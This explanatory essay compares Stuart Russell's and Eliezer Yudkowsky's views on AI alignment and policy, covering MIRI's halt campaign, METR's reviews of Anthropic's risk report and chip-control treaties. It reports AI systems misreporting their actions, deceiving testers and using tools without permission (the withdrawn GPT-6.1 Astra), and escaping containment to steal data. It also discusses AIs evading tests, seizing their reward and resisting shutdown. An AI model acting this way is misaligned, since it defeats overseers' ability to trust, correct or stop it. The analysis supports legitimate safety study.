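### The withdrawn model and Russell's interview

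OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and did not always report its actions honestly, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It also used outside tools and services without permission.

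The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Russell's argument implies that this kind of trouble will arise when developers reward finished tasks without fully specifying what the user would allow. A machine built on his principles would ask the user whenever the answer was likely to matter, but nobody has shown that a language model can be made to work that way. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, while keeping the same underlying model. That may well help, but on Russell's view it corrects one objective while developers continue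 to supply objectives to machines.

Russell responded, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, adds that he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He thinks it has led people to believe the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he calls unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

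This follows from the argument Stuart Russell has made since *Human Compatible*, though it sounds like a retreat from the hope of provably beneficial AI. If people can't state their objectives completely, a machine can't be certain of them, so a safe design has to work without that certainty.

A good tailor cannot know exactly how a customer wants a suit to fit, so he leaves extra cloth in the seams and holds a fitting before he finishes it. The suit may never be perfect, but his mistakes stay small enough to correct. If he assumed his first measurements were perfect and trimmed the cloth at once, a small error could ruin the suit. Perfect alignment would require a machine to know exactly what people want, but Russell wants one that keeps checking, as the tailor does.

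Russell's design still requires the machine to get some things right. It has to infer what people want from how they behave, and it has to stop when they tell it to. Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how to give a machine these abilities, and that a very capable one may decide it has learned enough about people's preferences and no longer needs to consult them. Russell can consistently call perfect alignment unattainable and a safe design attainable only if errors in how the machine learns are also small enough to correct.

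### What current evidence of safety rests on

If developers could already build a safe design, they should be able to give good evidence that a particular model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed attempt to do this. In it, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, training processes it designed adversarially, how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It considers some of this evidence weak, since the training processes alone make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". It also acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

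Passing a test is stronger evidence of safety when more misaligned models would fail it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes. If the tests catch 90 percent of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they catch half, it falls only to about 5 percent, and if a misaligned model can always recognize the tests and behave well, it stays at 10 percent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that tests are reliable only if the model cannot evade them. Tests are also unreliable if training has hidden the bad behaviour without removing it, which is a risk whenever developers train a model against the faults its tests reveal.

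METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing unpublished examples, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

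The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

Evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe does not show that it cares about people, because an indifferent model with the same abilities would produce the same evidence. Such evidence also becomes less reassuring as models improve, and this may already be happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

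The METR reviews don't settle the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky. They are compatible with alignment training having worked quite well, since weak evidence that a system is safe doesn't mean it is dangerous. But they do show that nobody can yet demonstrate that any highly capable system is safe because of its goals.

### Whether everyone would use a safe design

Even if researchers overcome all these obstacles, Russell does not expect a golden age to follow automatically. He thinks agreement on standards is possible once researchers agree on a design, because a serious failure would damage the whole industry, so companies would have a reason to prevent one. Enforcement worries him more, because somebody who wanted to take over the world might remove the safeguards and end up destroying the world instead. He notes that governments and companies have a poor record of stopping malicious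 software.

The risk depends heavily on the number of developers. If 20 of them could each build a dangerous system, and each had a 99 percent chance of using the safe design, the chance that all would use it is about 82 percent. With 200 developers, it falls to about 13 percent. These figures assume that developers decide independently and that one unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe. Safe systems might be able to contain an unsafe one, which would improve the odds. Russell told ERR that the spread of software cannot be stopped, so he has reason to expect the number of developers to grow.

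He also describes how people might hand more and more of their civilization to machines and lose the ability to run it, even if no one had bad intentions and the machines were not indifferent to people. The machines might advise against this and offer to step back, but because effort is tiring, people could choose designs that were a little more helpful than was good for them.

### What each explanation still has to assume

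The cause of a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is to fix. In the late twentieth century, many programs stored years as two digits. The mistake was easy to understand, but correcting it before 2000 took an enormous amount of work because the faulty dates were scattered through systems that people depended on. Russell may be right that fixed objectives are a mistake and still be wrong to expect that researchers can replace them in time.

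Russell's optimism also assumes that engineers can make the most capable systems learn about people in a way that lets people correct the systems' errors. *AssistanceZero* supports this assumption for a game in which the researchers know every goal. For language models it remains a hope, and Russell himself calls their training intrinsically unsafe, which counts against it. Someone who accepts his whole account of fixed objectives but doubts this assumption could be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

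Yudkowsky's pessimism also depends on more than the claim that acceptable minds are a small fraction of possible ones. As the bit-counting example showed, the chance of success depends on how far the builders' methods narrow the range toward acceptable minds. He has to assume that training supplies too little of what an acceptable mind needs, and that researchers won't find a better method before a failure they cannot undo. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release are slight evidence against this, because developers noticed a fault and had time to act. They would be much stronger evidence if anyone knew how many faults such tests miss.

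## What each account says researchers and governments should do

Russell argues that fixed objectives are the mistake and that researchers should replace the methods that rely on them. He still works on this, and he also wants governments to keep unsafe systems from being released. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI argue that training can leave a machine with a goal nobody chose, so researchers should learn how to give it a chosen goal and how to tell which goal it has. They spent most of two decades on that problem before they turned to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

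### Rebuilding AI without a known objective

If Russell's diagnosis is right, researchers have a great deal of work to do, because most standard AI methods take the objective as given. Route-finding is one of the simplest of these methods. Suppose the motorway takes 50 minutes and the coast road 60, and there is a 40 percent chance that the view is worth 20 minutes to the driver. A program that has to guess should choose the motorway, because the coast road is equivalent to 60 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 minutes on average. A program that can ask will take the coast road if the driver values the view, which is equivalent to 40 minutes, and the motorway otherwise. If the question annoys the driver as much as one more minute on the road, the average falls to 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 50 + 1 = 47 minutes.

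The program therefore has to search through possible questions as well as possible roads. If the driver's preferences were fully specified, it could drop a partial route as soon as it found a better way to the same junction. Because they aren't, it also has to keep every partial route that some plausible driver would prefer, and there may be a great many.

Planning and reinforcement learning would need similar changes. Reinforcement learning systems now treat reward as something to maximize, which gives a clever system a reason to seize control of it. Under Russell's principles, the reward would be evidence of what people want, so a machine that tampered with it would only lose information.

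The programme also needs realistic models of human behaviour. *AssistanceZero* found, on a small scale, that assistants performed worst when trained with a simulated person who made almost no mistakes.

Combining many people's preferences may be the most commercially urgent part. Russell told ERR that an AI should serve the interests of all humanity, not only its user's. He expects that people seeking profit will push their AI agents to steal inside information and trade on it. An agent that had perfectly learned its owner's preferences, but nobody else's, might comply. The off-switch game and *AssistanceZero* each involve one person and one machine, so neither addresses conflicts between an owner and everyone else.

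Russell also wants universities to look beyond neural networks. He compares training a network to training an electrical circuit, which he finds odd because people stopped wiring circuits for each calculation once they had programming languages. But a small change usually breaks a program, so gradient descent can't improve a program in tiny steps as it does a network. He suggests looking for languages in which programs could improve gradually. If researchers found one, they might be able to read a machine's objective in its code, although code that a computer wrote through millions of small changes might be as hard to follow as a network.

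### Giving a mind a chosen goal

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed research that fits the argument from possible minds. They wanted guarantees about what a machine is trying to do, which they thought would be easier to get than guarantees about what will happen. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, but could not have proved that it would beat Garry Kasparov.

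The goal also has to survive the machine's changes to itself. The paper's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. A machine should likewise protect a good goal, provided it can correctly predict what each change to its code will do. If a machine made a million changes in a row, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive all of them only about 37 percent of the time. If the chance were one in a billion, it would survive 99.9 percent of the time. Ordinary testing could hardly confirm a failure rate that low, so the researchers hoped for mathematical proofs.

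Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, is an obvious priority for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's diagnosis, because a trained model's behaviour may not reveal its goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search by hand and knew where to look for its aim, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, with no labelled part that holds a goal. Interpretability may not be enough, since a model could represent people's welfare without acting on it.

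Corrigibility matters on this account because the first attempt to choose an AI's goal will probably go wrong. Russell hopes to achieve it by making the AI uncertain about its objective, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it needs a separate solution.

### How MIRI came to campaign for a halt

From 2013, MIRI's technical work concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. In 2017 it moved to research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this research had "at this point, largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change in January 2024.

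MIRI gave two reasons for turning to policy work. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also gained some hope in politics. In March 2023 *TIME* published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

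In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned global restrictions on AI but did not pursue the idea, because they thought AI's benefits and the advantage it gives to competitors would make a treaty difficult to enforce. MIRI later came to favour a treaty because it changed its mind about how fast research was going and what governments might do. The belief that a friendly AI must be picked out of an enormous range of possible minds cannot explain the change, since Yudkowsky and colleagues already described the task that way in 2010.

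Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed, writing in a footnote to the announcement that research was the institute's greater advantage in the longer run. She thought government advisers and AI companies needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. The reader pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, and the difficulty turned out to lie in their concepts. This is a fair reason not to call alignment hopeless, but not a reason to expect a breakthrough like Einstein's before somebody builds superintelligence.

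According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky think people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. They would first enhance human intelligence, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. This fits the argument from possible minds quite well, because an enhanced human starts from the one small region of mind design space known to contain minds that care about people. Enhancement could still move a mind out of that region.

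### What MIRI and the 2025 book demand

MIRI (2024) said in May of that year that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It refused to ask for less because it feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to a useless compromise. In the meantime, it asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt development.

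MIRI wants the halt to be temporary. It says that people should build machines smarter than humans once they know how to do so safely, and that never building them would be tragic.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance researchers compared this plan with several alternatives, including light regulation like today's, unilateral control of AI development worldwide, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. They judged that all the alternatives carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and that only an off switch followed by a halt was acceptable.

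*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the demand to a general audience in September 2025. The book suggests that international monitoring might begin when somebody has more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 in mid-2025, so eight would have cost about $240,000. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares call illustrative because they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

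MIRI's researchers followed this in November with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Besides controlling chips and training, the agreement would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The researchers ask what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent, so their case does not require Yudkowsky's near certainty. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist.

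The ban on research could conflict with Russell's programme. A better way to plan under uncertainty might make a machine more willing to defer, but it might also make it more capable. Whoever enforces the agreement would have to decide whether to allow research on such a method.

In October 2026, Soares called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, and on researchers to work on specialized uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. MIRI has more money to argue for this than it had expected. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025 and soon afterwards received $10 million from a single donor, Dustin Moskovitz.

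### Russell's conditions for release

In September 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV asked Russell about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the advance of AI models. Russell said merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track", which a developer could cross only after showing that its system had the necessary safety properties, and he thought Amodei was really asking for this too. Makers of aeroplanes and medicines already have to meet such requirements before they can sell their products.

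Russell said developers must "demonstrate" safety, which is a weaker demand than mathematical proof. A drug company demonstrates safety through trials, and it can stop a trial that goes badly. Trials work less well for a machine that might recognize that it is being tested, or do irreversible harm during the test. Russell told NDTV that an AI planning a catastrophe would have a reason to make it irreversible, because governments would respond to a smaller catastrophe by shutting the industry down.

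A condition on release may also come too late to prevent a loss of control. Russell's example was a group of OpenAI systems that escaped containment, broke into another company, Hugging Face, and stole information. Because they had escaped, a rule about what companies may offer to the public might not have stopped them. But Russell went further in the same interview and asked for "cast-iron guarantees" that an AI people could lose control of "cannot be built, let alone deployed", which is close to MIRI's demand.

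According to Mint, he told a conference in India in November that China regulated AI more strictly than the United States or Europe, because Chinese AI companies need licences and must pass government tests to get them. He said that the United States has only a few state disclosure rules and that its AI companies deny liability for harm their systems cause.

Russell also wants shutdown mechanisms that nobody can remove. In the ERR interview from the same month, he argued that manufacturers should build a lock against dangerous systems into the chips. For AI agents, he wants a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving system could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. He considers this technically difficult but essential.

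The lock and the code are for machines that resist, including the ones companies are building now. They do not come from his theory of objectives, and a machine built on his three principles should have no reason to crack the code.

MIRI warned in an autumn 2026 memo that agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so nobody could simply switch them off. Russell agrees that people couldn't simply switch such systems off. He told the conference that an AI might take over the internet to protect itself, and that shutting the internet down could cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people. He proposes installing a shutdown mechanism beforehand, which helps only if it covers almost every chip that could run a dangerous system.

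### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, published a short statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon among the statement's supporters.

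Russell signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. He described it as simply a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that Soares also supported it, although he would have written a different statement. Neither source lists Yudkowsky or Bostrom among the signers, but each names only a few of the many thousands.

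Russell and Soares could back the same sentence because it doesn't specify how long the prohibition would last. Someone who thinks researchers already have the outline of a safe design can read it as a safety standard that a good developer will eventually meet, while someone who thinks nobody knows how to begin can read it as a halt lasting decades.

The policy writer Dean Ball objected to this vagueness. He could not see how existing research would continue under a rule that superintelligence must first be shown to be safe, and he feared that enforcing the rule would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully agree on a goal before they agree on how to reach it. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. These replies defend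 the statement as an expression of concern but do not answer Ball's question about enforcement, which any law based on the statement would have to settle.

Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti's organization, ControlAI, has circulated a draft US bill that would prohibit superintelligence without restricting other AI development.

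### Where the next research grant would go

The table shows what each diagnosis implies for five lines of work. Some entries are inferences from the diagnosis, not positions that Russell or Yudkowsky has stated.

| Line of work | If Russell's diagnosis is right | If Yudkowsky's diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Central, because people cannot state their objectives completely | Of little use until somebody finds a good learning rule and can make a machine follow it |
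| Interpretability | Useful for checking today's systems, but less needed if engineers build systems from readable parts | Central, because good behaviour does not reveal a system's goals |
| Corrigibility | Should follow from uncertainty about the objective | Needs separate research, because that uncertainty may not last |
| Formal guarantees | Worth pursuing for machines designed to be uncertain | Desirable, but hard to obtain for systems that people train and do not understand |
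| A halt | Justified for any system whose developer cannot show that it is safe | Justified until researchers can reliably choose a machine's goals |

If a foundation could pay for only one project, a follower of Russell might extend the assistance game to a language model that does office work for several people, and test whether the model still accepts correction after learning a lot about them. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's diagnosis might instead have one team train several models that behave alike but have different hidden goals, and ask another team to identify those goals by looking inside the models.

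The choice between the two projects depends largely on how developers will build the most capable systems. If engineers can program uncertainty about the objective directly, the first project addresses the central problem. If they have to train a network to be uncertain, goal misgeneralization could leave it with habits that only look like deference, and researchers will need the second project's methods to detect this. Companies will probably keep training networks for at least the next few years, so the second project has the stronger case, even for someone who shares Russell's hopes.

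Yudkowsky and Soares might well reject both. Soares has compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans in their laboratory, which helps but does not make their immortality potion work.

### Policies that depend on timing and enforcement

People who agree about where bad goals come from can still disagree about whether to halt AI development, because the decision also depends on how much time safety research needs and how much it has. Suppose a research programme has an even chance of making AI safe but needs 15 years. If superintelligence arrives in three years, the programme will be too late to help. A halt that delayed superintelligence by 12 years would give the programme time to finish. This is true whether the researchers are studying assistance games or the insides of neural networks.

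In 2022 Russell thought there was time to carry out his programme, but in November 2026 he put AGI one to four years away. For comparison, the median forecast among most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023 was nine years. Rebuilding most branches of AI in one to four years seems very unlikely, so Russell now has a strong reason to want a barrier even if his diagnosis and remedy are both correct.

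MIRI's position also depends on timing. Under its 2024 announcement, a commenter writing as one of its staff said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they didn't expect alignment research to be too slow. Bostrom also starts from the range of possible minds, but his calculations about when to build superintelligence could favour either waiting or going ahead, depending on the assumptions.

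Russell and Soares both think enforcement should focus on chips. Russell wants locks in chips because he thinks nobody can control software. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), that the United States and China should treat advanced chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and he thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to stop everyone else.

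Tracking chips works only while dangerous systems need more of them than anyone can hide. MIRI's researchers think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. The book's threshold of eight chips would leave a wide margin for more efficient methods, but inspectors would also have to monitor universities and small companies that have no intention of building a superintelligence.
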